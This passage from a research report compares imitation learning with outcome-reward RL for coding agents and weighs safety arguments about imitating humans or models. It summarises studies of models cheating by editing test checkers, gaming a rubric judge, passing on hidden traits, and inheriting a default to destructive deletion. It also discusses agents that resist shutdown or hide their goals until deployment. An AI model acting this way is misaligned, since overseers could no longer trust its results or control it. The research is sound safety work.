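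The pattern also holds outside agent training. *OpenThoughts* (2025), an earlier project on single-answer reasoning problems, found that QwQ-32B was the best teacher for code, mathematics and science by a statistically significant margin. QwQ-32B is a 32-billion-parameter model that shows its full reasoning. The Qwen team trained it with RL, rewarding correct mathematical answers and code that passed its tests. So the good teachers in these comparisons are open models with visible reasoning, and outcome rewards helped produce that reasoning.

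A teacher can also be useful for its habits rather than its score. After the RL stage, Song and colleagues gave their student further demonstrations by MiniMax-M2 and GLM-4.6, this time with a tool that jumps to where a function is defined. The student's score barely changed, from 61.4% to 61.0%, but its average run fell from 111 to 92 steps. They caution that the extra training may have shortened the runs in other ways too.

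### Recordings of people

People are the obvious source of demonstrations without any outcome-rewarded training behind them. OpenAI's Video PreTraining project of 2022 showed that this could work at scale in the game Minecraft, and also where it stopped:

1. OpenAI paid contractors to play while it recorded their keyboard and mouse. About 2,000 hours of this went into the next step.
2. It trained a model to infer from video which keys and buttons the player had pressed. The model could look at later frames as well as earlier ones, which makes this much easier than deciding what to do next.
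3. It ran this model on about 70,000 hours of Minecraft videos from the internet, which gave each frame an estimated action.
4. It trained an agent to imitate the result.

At roughly $20 an hour, the contractors' 2,000 hours would have cost about $40,000, which is little for a dataset 35 times as large as their own recordings. The agent learned to chop down trees and make a crafting table, which takes a skilled player about 50 seconds. With more imitation on selected recordings, it could make stone tools. It needed RL to make a diamond pickaxe, which takes a skilled player more than 20 minutes, and succeeded in only 2.5% of ten-minute games. RL without the imitation stage earned almost no reward. Today's coding agents also learn basic skills by imitation and harder ones through RL.

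The method relies on the screen showing almost everything that matters. A viewer can usually tell from a video which button a player pressed, but the reasons for an action in office work or programming are mostly invisible. OpenCUA, a 2025 project led from the University of Hong Kong, collected about 22,600 recordings of people using ordinary desktop programs and websites. The recordings contained clicks and keystrokes but no reasoning, so the researchers had a Claude model write the reasoning for each step afterwards. Their largest agent, with 72 billion parameters, completed 45.0% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, a test of everyday computer use. People complete about 72% of the original OSWorld tasks.

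Recordings of programmers without written reasoning would resemble the runs from which Shen and colleagues deleted the reasoning, and training on those runs did not improve their student model. If a language model writes the reasoning, the student copies text from a model whose own training probably included RL. Programmers could avoid this by explaining their thinking aloud as they work, but this would slow them down, and people often can't say why they looked in one file before another.

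Human demonstrations are also expensive. Suppose a programmer costs $60 an hour and takes 45 minutes to record one repair with explanations. Each run then costs $45, while Together AI paid about 50 cents per model-generated run and about 84 cents per successful one. Having people record as many runs as SWE-Master's 12,567 would cost about $570,000, and matching CoderForge-Preview's 155,144 would cost about $7 million. Almost no university group could afford either, though a large AI company could.

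### Steps rebuilt from finished code

Public code projects contain a much larger record of human work than any recording programme could produce. Their histories store every accepted change, often with a description and tests, but not how the programmer got there. The Django fix, for example, appears as a few changed lines, without the search that found the file or the reasoning that identified the `$`.

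Most recent projects therefore use these histories only as a source of tasks. Liang and colleagues examined 102,582 accepted changes from 3,971 Python projects. They ran each project's tests before and after the change, and kept the change if it made at least one failing test pass and no passing test fail. This left 2,308 changes, or 2.2%. About three quarters of all the changes made no difference to the test results. The whole process took 30 hours. Using one software environment for all changes made to a project in the same quarter of a year helped shorten it.

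This is an inexpensive way to collect human work along with a means of checking it. Some of the changes date from 2012, before any language model could have written them. But the steps in the demonstrations came from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini, which made 8,454 attempts at the resulting tasks. Liang and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter student model on 3,693 of these attempts, including some in which a test failed and the agent then fixed its mistake. The student scored 30.0% on SWE-bench Verified.

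Other researchers have tried to recover the steps. P2T used the official fix to guide the teacher, but a language model still wrote every step. daVinci-Dev, another 2026 project, rearranges public code changes into something like an agent's run, with the relevant files before the edits, and trains on a very large amount of this text. In Song and colleagues' table, it scores 56.1% with a 32-billion-parameter model and 58.5% with a 72-billion-parameter one. These are the best results here for an agent trained largely on reconstructed human work, but the training ends with imitation of language-model agents, so the scores don't measure how well the agent would do on the human part alone.

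### Teachers that never had outcome rewards

A third option is to imitate a model whose developer didn't use outcome rewards. Golubev and colleagues came close to this when they trained Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on its own successful runs, after which it scored 20.5%. But they used tests to select those runs, so a strict rule against outcome rewards would exclude this method too.

SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym may have used teachers with less outcome-reward training than those in later projects. Their teachers, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 models, date from before OpenAI and Anthropic began to sell models that reason at length before answering. Neither company has published enough about its training to rule out outcome rewards on code, and both used RL from human or AI ratings. If these models count as free of outcome rewards, R2E-Gym's 34.4% is the highest score in this report for a 32-billion-parameter student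 of such a teacher. The best students of newer models score more than 20 points higher, but they also learned from far more runs, and much longer ones.

LogicStar matched SWE-agent-LM with 800 runs, so this gap may not be due to the teachers. Better preparation of R2E-Gym's data might have closed much of it. No one seems to have retested these older teachers with current methods, which would be cheap to do as long as the models remain available.

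### Who may copy whom

Developers of closed models restrict copying by contract as well as by hiding the models' reasoning. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using model output to build competing models. Researchers have still published collections of runs by Claude and GPT models, including the R2E-Gym, SWE-smith and SWE-Next data. Teams that want clearer permission copy models with published weights, such as Qwen, GLM and MiniMax, whose licences generally allow it. These models also show their full reasoning, which seems to make them better teachers. Together AI also checked the licences of the underlying code, and kept only runs on projects that had an open licence at the exact version used.

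This became a public dispute in February 2026, when Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to train their own models. MiniMax made one of SWE-Master's two teachers, and Moonshot makes Kimi K2.5, one of the best teachers in Raoof and colleagues' comparison. If the accusation is right, some students in the tables above may be imitating Claude indirectly, and no one outside those companies can tell how much. Anthropic's account is an allegation by a competitor, and the teams that later used these open models as teachers had no part in the conduct it describes.

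These restrictions affect imitation more than RL. A developer who trains on outcomes needs tasks, tests and computing power, and can get these without a competitor's consent. A developer who relies on imitation needs a better model that someone is willing to let others copy. At present, those models come from companies that train with RL and then publish the weights. If they stopped publishing, or if closed developers became better at detecting copying, the supply of new demonstrations would run out. Existing students would keep their skills but fall behind.

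### The experiment nobody has run

No published agent has achieved strong results without outcome rewards somewhere in its history, so nobody can say how much of the success of imitation comes from the RL that trained the teachers. A test would have to start with a model that had only been pre-trained, on text collected before reasoning models became common, because more recent web text contains a lot of their output. Programmers would record the demonstrations and explain their thinking aloud, and ordinary speech recognition would transcribe the explanations. No language model trained with outcome rewards would write the tasks, select them or judge the runs.

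A second copy of the starting model would learn from an equal number of GLM-4.6 runs on the same tasks, in the same harness and with the same length limit. Both copies would then attempt new tasks that neither group of demonstrators had seen. With 500 tasks, the comparison could reliably detect a gap of about 7 points or more.

Even a large gap would need careful interpretation, because human and model runs differ in more than their origin. A programmer who knows Django will open the right file without searching, so the run teaches the student nothing about how to search. A third student, trained on runs by an older model such as Qwen2.5-72B, would help separate the effect of such differences from that of outcome rewards. The older model's runs would look like those of other language-model agents, but its developer has not described training it with outcome rewards on software tasks.

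The recordings would be the largest expense. The scores of LogicStar's student model first leveled off at about 800 runs, which would cost $36,000 at $45 each. But they began to rise again only after about 1,600 runs, so a useful test would probably need around 3,000, or about $135,000 worth. Together AI spent roughly that much generating the CoderForge-Preview data with Qwen3-Coder-480B.

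## Whether an imitator takes on its teacher's dispositions

The main reason to pay programmers to record their work would be safety. A model trained to act as a person would is never selected for its results, so it should be less likely to learn shortcuts or goals that nobody intended. But this argument applies only when the teacher is human, and almost every published agent was trained to imitate another model.

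### The safety argument

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) warns about long-term planning agents. When the Center for AI Policy interviewed Michael Cohen, the first author, that year, the host defined such an agent as an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer those it expects to serve a given goal better over a long time. Cohen's main example is an agent trained with RL over long horizons. An agent that is very good at maximising its reward has an incentive to remove anything that might interrupt the reward, including people who might switch it off. Tests are unlikely to reveal this, because an agent that recognises a test has a reason to behave well until it is over. Cohen and colleagues therefore propose that governments prohibit developers from building sufficiently capable agents of this kind.

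In the interview, Cohen said regulators could exempt systems that are basically "pure human imitations". The reasoning, given in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025), is that no person has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then accepted human extinction would be a very poor imitation of anyone, and easy to tell apart from a person. Training pushes the model toward being indistinguishable from people, so a better imitator should be less likely to behave this way.

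The claim concerns only extinction and implies little about everyday reliability. Programmers sometimes delete the wrong file or write code that only satisfies the tests, and a faithful copy of them would do the same.

Supporters of imitation accept that it limits what an agent can do. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen and Hutter proposed a different kind of cautious agent because it might outperform some of the people who guide it, which they did not expect of an imitator. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) says that imitation has many of the safety benefits of the approach it recommends, but that there is no reason to believe an imitator would become more capable than the people it copies. Both the safety and the limit arise because training rewards only resemblance. Cohen's partial answer in the interview is that copies of people could supervise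 one another, which would amount to an organisation of people.

Long tasks raise a further difficulty because an agent can't reset its environment after each mistake. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021) contains the first formal results for an imitator in an environment that never resets, including finite bounds on its errors. These bounds apply to an idealised learner, not to a language model fine-tuned on trajectories.

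### Two doubts about copying people

In *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano agrees that a "copycat" agent has a real advantage, because an agent that never does anything its user wouldn't do can't scheme to take over the world unless the user would. But he objects that a real agent can't copy a person exactly, and that the best inexact copy may be useless.

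His example is a robot learning to stack blocks from a person. The person succeeds 95% of the time, in about 3 seconds, and knocks the pile over the other 5%. The robot can stack the blocks only slowly, in 10 seconds, but it can knock them over just as the person does. Suppose it fails with probability $q$ and otherwise succeeds slowly. The person never succeeds slowly, so the two can do the same thing only by both failing, which happens with probability

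$$0.05 \times q$$

This is highest when the robot always fails. Minimizing the ordinary imitation loss also makes the robot always fail, because the robot can't affect the loss's term for fast successes, and the remaining term, $-0.05\log q$, is lowest at $q = 1$. People would want the robot to stack the blocks slowly, which nobody demonstrated.

Christiano concludes that imitation doesn't guarantee that the agent will do only what the person would do. The agent can't copy the person exactly, so its behaviour depends on how it approximates them. The obvious alternative is to train the agent to maximise either the outcome or a rater's score for how well each action reproduces the intended one. He calls this sensible, but he hoped to repair direct imitation instead because maximisation has its own problems.

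A failure like the robot's has since appeared in on-policy distillation. In *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), researchers sorted a student's responses into ten groups by how much the teacher's probabilities favoured them. In one setting, the favoured responses were more accurate. In another, built around Qwen3-4B, they were less accurate, and the signal favoured pathological responses that the student rarely produced at first. Training made those responses common, and the student's performance collapsed. The student recovered when the researchers masked them, and starting from a cleaner model avoided the collapse. Thinking Machines called this kind of signal "unhackable", which seems too strong, since a student can score well on it without doing good work.

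David Krueger's doubt in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019) is about what the model learns internally. He argues in three steps:

1. A flexible model that favours simple explanations, trained to imitate human decisions, should learn a good approximation of the process behind them, and that process involves planning.
2. The model won't learn exactly the right process.
3. It might therefore learn a planning process with different aims, which could seek power or resources as a means to them.

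For example, a person may plan only a limited time ahead, while the model may learn to plan the same way without the limit. Krueger is uncertain how much this matters. He adds that the worry applies to imitating any teacher, human or not, that makes decisions by planning over a long horizon.

Cohen and Hutter reply that a model has to fit all its training data, and that it would be strangely cumbersome to explain the data by supposing that people act like people in most situations and like perfect optimisers in a few. No person has ever planned like a perfect optimiser. Even someone who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper acts nothing like an agent that first takes over the world to make sure the paper is good.

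The disagreement depends partly on whether the training data includes situations in which short-term and long-term planning lead to different actions. The Django bug isn't one, because a planner with a ten-minute horizon and one with a ten-year horizon would both find the file, change the pattern and run the tests. Their actions would differ on a job lasting weeks, with access to money or spare computers, but agent demonstrations are far shorter. Cohen and Hutter's reply is therefore more convincing for a model that has learned from a great deal of long human activity than for one trained on short repairs. Krueger didn't expect the systems that people build in the coming decades to be near-perfect imitators.

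### When the teacher is a model

Cohen and Hutter's central premise is a fact about people. If the teacher is instead a model such as GLM-4.6 or Qwen3-Coder-480B, the corresponding claim is only that a good student won't do anything its teacher wouldn't. Outcome rewards have already shaped that teacher, so copying it removes the student's own search for new shortcuts but not any shortcuts the teacher has already learned.

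Such a student is also hard to classify under the proposed rule. Nobody designed it to prefer the plan that best serves a goal, but it copies an agent that training may have given that preference. It is also not a pure imitation of humans. Cohen described even the chatbots of 2024 as hybrids, because they get their strength from imitating human text but are also trained with RL on human ratings.

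In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor and colleagues built a dataset in which most demonstrations deliberately gamed the scoring of harmless tasks. Models fine-tuned on it then behaved in misaligned ways in other settings. This shows that supervised training can spread a bad habit well beyond the examples, but no careful developer would train on data made up mostly of cheating.

In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied a more realistic case, in which the cheating got into the data by accident. The model is asked to solve an arithmetic puzzle by filling in a line of code. It can also edit the files that state and check the puzzle, so it can pass the test without solving the puzzle. The researchers can always tell when this happens, because the arithmetic is easy to check.

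About 16,000 attempts were collected from OpenAI's o4-mini, and the 15,599 that passed were kept. About 1.2% of these, or fewer than 200, passed by cheating, which o4-mini did when it couldn't find a solution.

The researchers trained eight models with RL alone, and only two learned to cheat. They then took models that hadn't cheated, trained them to imitate the o4-mini attempts, and repeated the RL. After imitation, the models still cheated on almost none of the puzzles. But within 100 steps of RL some began to cheat, and the rate peaked at 80 to 90% for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B. Llama-3.1-8B never cheated, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

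The cheating also spread to HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming exercises. GPT-5-nano judged which solutions passed the visible tests by cheating. Their share rose over the whole training from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and from 3% to 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. For Qwen3-8B, it was 3% after imitation and 17% after RL. These figures are rough because GPT-5-nano agreed only moderately to substantially with human labels.

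This is fairly reassuring for a developer who stops after imitation, because the copied habit hardly showed until RL on outcome rewards brought it out. But most developers add RL, and anyone who downloads a published student model can train it further with RL without knowing what its demonstrations contained.

The model that had imitated o4-mini cheated by altering the checker, while a smaller model trained with RL alone altered the puzzle. Khalifa and colleagues infer that the demonstrations taught a particular way of cheating as well as a tendency to cheat. This is plausible, but the comparison can't establish it because the models also differ in size.

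*OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a similar pattern outside coding, in models trained to answer science questions while another model, the judge, scored their answers against a list of criteria called a rubric. One model first imitated answers that a teacher had written to satisfy the rubric. During later RL, it increasingly claimed that its answers met the criteria without supplying the required content. After 600 steps, a search for telltale phrases flagged 75.2% of its answers, compared with 1.7% for a model that had started with on-policy distillation. When the researchers told the judge to ignore such claims, the first model's score fell from 0.830 to 0.404 and the second's from 0.894 to 0.889.

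### Traits that don't appear in the data

People could in principle find o4-mini's cheats by reading the demonstrations, but Cloud and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a student can also pick up a trait from data that contains no sign of it. In a typical experiment, they told a teacher model that it loved cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded replies containing anything except numbers and trained a student on the rest. The student then named cats more often when asked about its favourite animal. The effect was reliable for OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models. It appeared mainly when teacher and student came from the same base model and so shared their starting weights.

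A short calculation shows why the starting weights could matter. Suppose teacher and student begin with identical parameters, and the teacher takes one small training step of size $\epsilon$ to reduce some loss $L_T$, for example one that is low when the model talks about cats. Let $g$ be the gradient of $L_T$ at the shared starting point. The student then takes one small step of size $\eta$ toward matching the teacher's probabilities on unrelated text. To a first approximation, this changes the student's own cat loss by

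$$\Delta L_T \approx -\eta\,\epsilon\, g^{\top} F g \;\le\; 0$$

Here $F$ is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the model's probabilities on that text change when its parameters change. The text affects the result only through $F$, and $g^{\top}Fg$ is never negative, so the student's cat loss falls or stays the same even if the text is all numbers. If the student and teacher start from different parameters, the student's own gradient replaces one of the two $g$'s, and the loss can rise or fall. The calculation covers only one tiny step, and real training takes thousands.

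Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by freezing the model's own parameters and training a small add-on, whose size is set by its rank. Before fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of answers. After LoRA training on numbers from a teacher that preferred wolves, the rate was 20.8% at rank 8, 50.4% at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. The effect disappeared when they trained all the model's parameters.

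The effect also depended on the system prompt. A student trained under Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in at most 13.1% of answers when tested with no system prompt, and in at most 19.9% when the system prompt named ChatGPT. Nief and colleagues conclude that this is an unstable way for a trait to pass from one model to another. Their experiments don't cover the OpenAI models, for which the original effect was most reliable, because OpenAI doesn't explain how its fine-tuning service works.

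### A student that learned to delete

Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, looked for the same effect in agents:

1. They fine-tuned a teacher, Llama-3.1-8B, on 150 tasks in which deleting something was the right answer, until it chose deletion at least 80% of the time.
2. The teacher wrote 400 short plans for safe tasks, such as producing a report.
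3. The researchers discarded every plan that used a deletion tool or any of a long list of related words. This left between 64 and 245 plans, depending on the training run.
4. A fresh copy of the starting model trained on those plans.
5. It then faced 100 ambiguous tasks, such as dealing with a suspicious file, where it could delete or do something reversible.

Of the two control students, one copied a teacher trained on random harmless tasks, and the other copied a teacher trained on the same 150 tasks with each deletion replaced by a reversible action. In the last two columns below, the agents could investigate before acting, and their actions took effect in a simulated environment for up to eight turns.

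| Agent | Deletes first, one-shot plan | Deletes first, several turns | Runs that destroyed something |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 1.2% | 3.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of the random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.1% | 5.4% |
| Student of the reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 4.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of the deletion-biased teacher | 35.5% | 24.9% | 33.9% |

The random-task control shows that some of the one-shot effect did not come from a bias toward deletion. Training on short plans taught the students to act immediately, sometimes destructively. This mostly went away when they could look around first, but the deletion-biased student still chose deletion about 20 points more often than either control.

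The size of the effect is very uncertain. Three training runs gave one-shot rates of 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%. The researchers used LoRA throughout, so Nief and colleagues' objection may apply here. They also deliberately gave the teacher an extreme bias, and the student trained on an average of only 145 plans, each about a sentence long. On TerminalBench, which had real commands and longer runs, the student of a teacher biased toward granting everyone full access to files did so first in 2 of 26 tasks, which the researchers say they can't distinguish from noise.

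When the instructions forbade destruction, students almost always complied, with destructive rates of 0 to 3% in nearly every condition and 14.1% in one. The inherited disposition looks more like a default to deletion in unclear cases than a goal of deleting things. But long tasks contain many unclear cases, and instructions can't anticipate them all.

### Screening and dilution

Two natural remedies are to remove the bad demonstrations or to add enough good ones that the bad ones stop mattering. The strongest evidence for removal comes from Khalifa and colleagues, who removed every cheating attempt from the o4-mini data and trained Qwen2.5-7B on the rest. Cheating then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles honestly, more than under any other remedy they tried.

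Software repair has no check as reliable as the arithmetic, because cheats pass the tests. Developers can search the logs for known tricks, as Ahmad and colleagues did. If a search caught nine cheats in ten, about 0.12% of the o4-mini data would still be cheats. Khalifa and colleagues didn't test a level that low, and it might be harmless.

Screening did much worse against the deletion bias. After the word filter, Dang, Xie and Younis had another model, Qwen2.5-14B, read the remaining plans from three training runs, and it removed only one. Students trained on the screened plans had an average one-shot deletion rate of 41.8%, no lower than before. Qwen2.5-14B had caught all five destructive plans in a small test, but it read one plan at a time, and the signal may not have been in any single plan.

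The filter itself may have passed on the bias. It removed between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans, so the selection of remaining tasks could have carried information about the teacher. But the filter kept most of the plans from teachers with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and their students still picked up the bias. The researchers couldn't identify what transmits it. They recommend testing both teacher and student on ambiguous tasks instead of relying on inspection of the data.

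The evidence is mixed on whether diluting cheating demonstrations with honest ones reduces cheating. Khalifa and colleagues trained three small models on 2,000 demonstrations, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were cheats, and then applied RL. Cheating started later with 5% than with the larger shares. With 5%, Qwen2.5-3B settled at about 19% cheating, compared with 45 to 52% for the larger shares, but Llama-3.2-3B ended at about 80% whatever the share. Qwen2.5-3B had cheated in about 60% of attempts in RL without any imitation, so the mostly honest demonstrations may even have protected it. But a 1.2% share of cheats was enough to start the larger models cheating. Dang, Xie and Younis didn't try mixing the biased teacher's plans with clean ones.

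Another precaution is to choose a teacher from a different model family. When the deletion-biased Llama taught Qwen2.5-7B, the one-shot rate rose from 16.2% to an average of 25.5%, a much smaller increase than when one copy of Llama taught another, and in one of the three training runs it fell below the starting rate. Most public coding agents already have this protection, because they learned from GLM or MiniMax models or from a much larger Qwen. But this precaution can rule out the most effective teacher. In Hou and colleagues' mathematics experiments, the best teacher was an RL-trained copy of the student's own starting model, and hidden traits seem to pass most easily between models related in this way.

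### Whether long tasks make any capable agent goal-directed

One view is that an agent that can finish a month-long project must be pursuing goals, however it learned, because it has to keep the intended result in mind, notice when it has drifted and choose steps that correct its course. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, holds that if a model can simulate a person reasoning from ends to means, the ability to reason that way exists somewhere inside it. Krueger's argument supports a similar conclusion, since the simplest model of long, purposeful behaviour may be a planner.

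Cohen and Hutter accept that an imitator may be able to plan but deny that this ability would take control of it. A planning routine needs a goal, a set of available actions and a model of their effects. An imitator uses such a routine to predict what a person would do next, so the goal it gives the routine is that person's. The resulting plan affects the world only if the imitator outputs it. The imitator also has to predict human reasoning, which Cohen and Hutter call "a bit lazy, pretty high quality", and people rarely pursue a goal regardless of the consequences.

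They also consider a model containing a part with its own goals, which imitates well during training only to protect itself until deployment. They argue that this part would contribute nothing to the predictions except approval of the imitation, which a constant could do equally well, so training would tend to gradually remove it. They admit that the argument isn't conclusive, because it depends on the model's architecture.

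They also argue that a part directing the model's internal computation would never have observed its own choices affecting the outside world, so it would have little reason to model such effects. This holds for training on stored trajectories, but less well for DAgger and on-policy distillation, in which the student acts and then observes the results, although each training target is still only the next action. The methods that best correct a student's mistakes on long tasks may therefore weaken one part of the safety argument.

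These replies also assume that the teacher is a person. An agent trained with outcome rewards may pursue a passing result more single-mindedly than any programmer, and a good copy would do the same on similar tasks, whether or not the copy has anything we would call a goal. Song and colleagues' student took more steps per task after RL than before, so demonstrations from an RL-trained agent may well show that persistence.

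In the interview, Cohen raised a related worry about pure imitators. He said a very good one might need abilities well beyond human ones to predict people accurately, even though it would still behave at a human level. Further training toward some other objective might then bring out those abilities. Khalifa and colleagues saw a small version of this with a bad habit instead of an ability. The cheating their models had copied stayed almost invisible until the models were trained with RL.

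Long tasks give developers a reason to do that kind of further training. A person who works on a project for months keeps learning, while an imitator with fixed parameters can retain only as much new information as fits in its context. If developers let the agent keep learning from its own results, it might keep up, but the safety argument for pure imitation would no longer apply to it.
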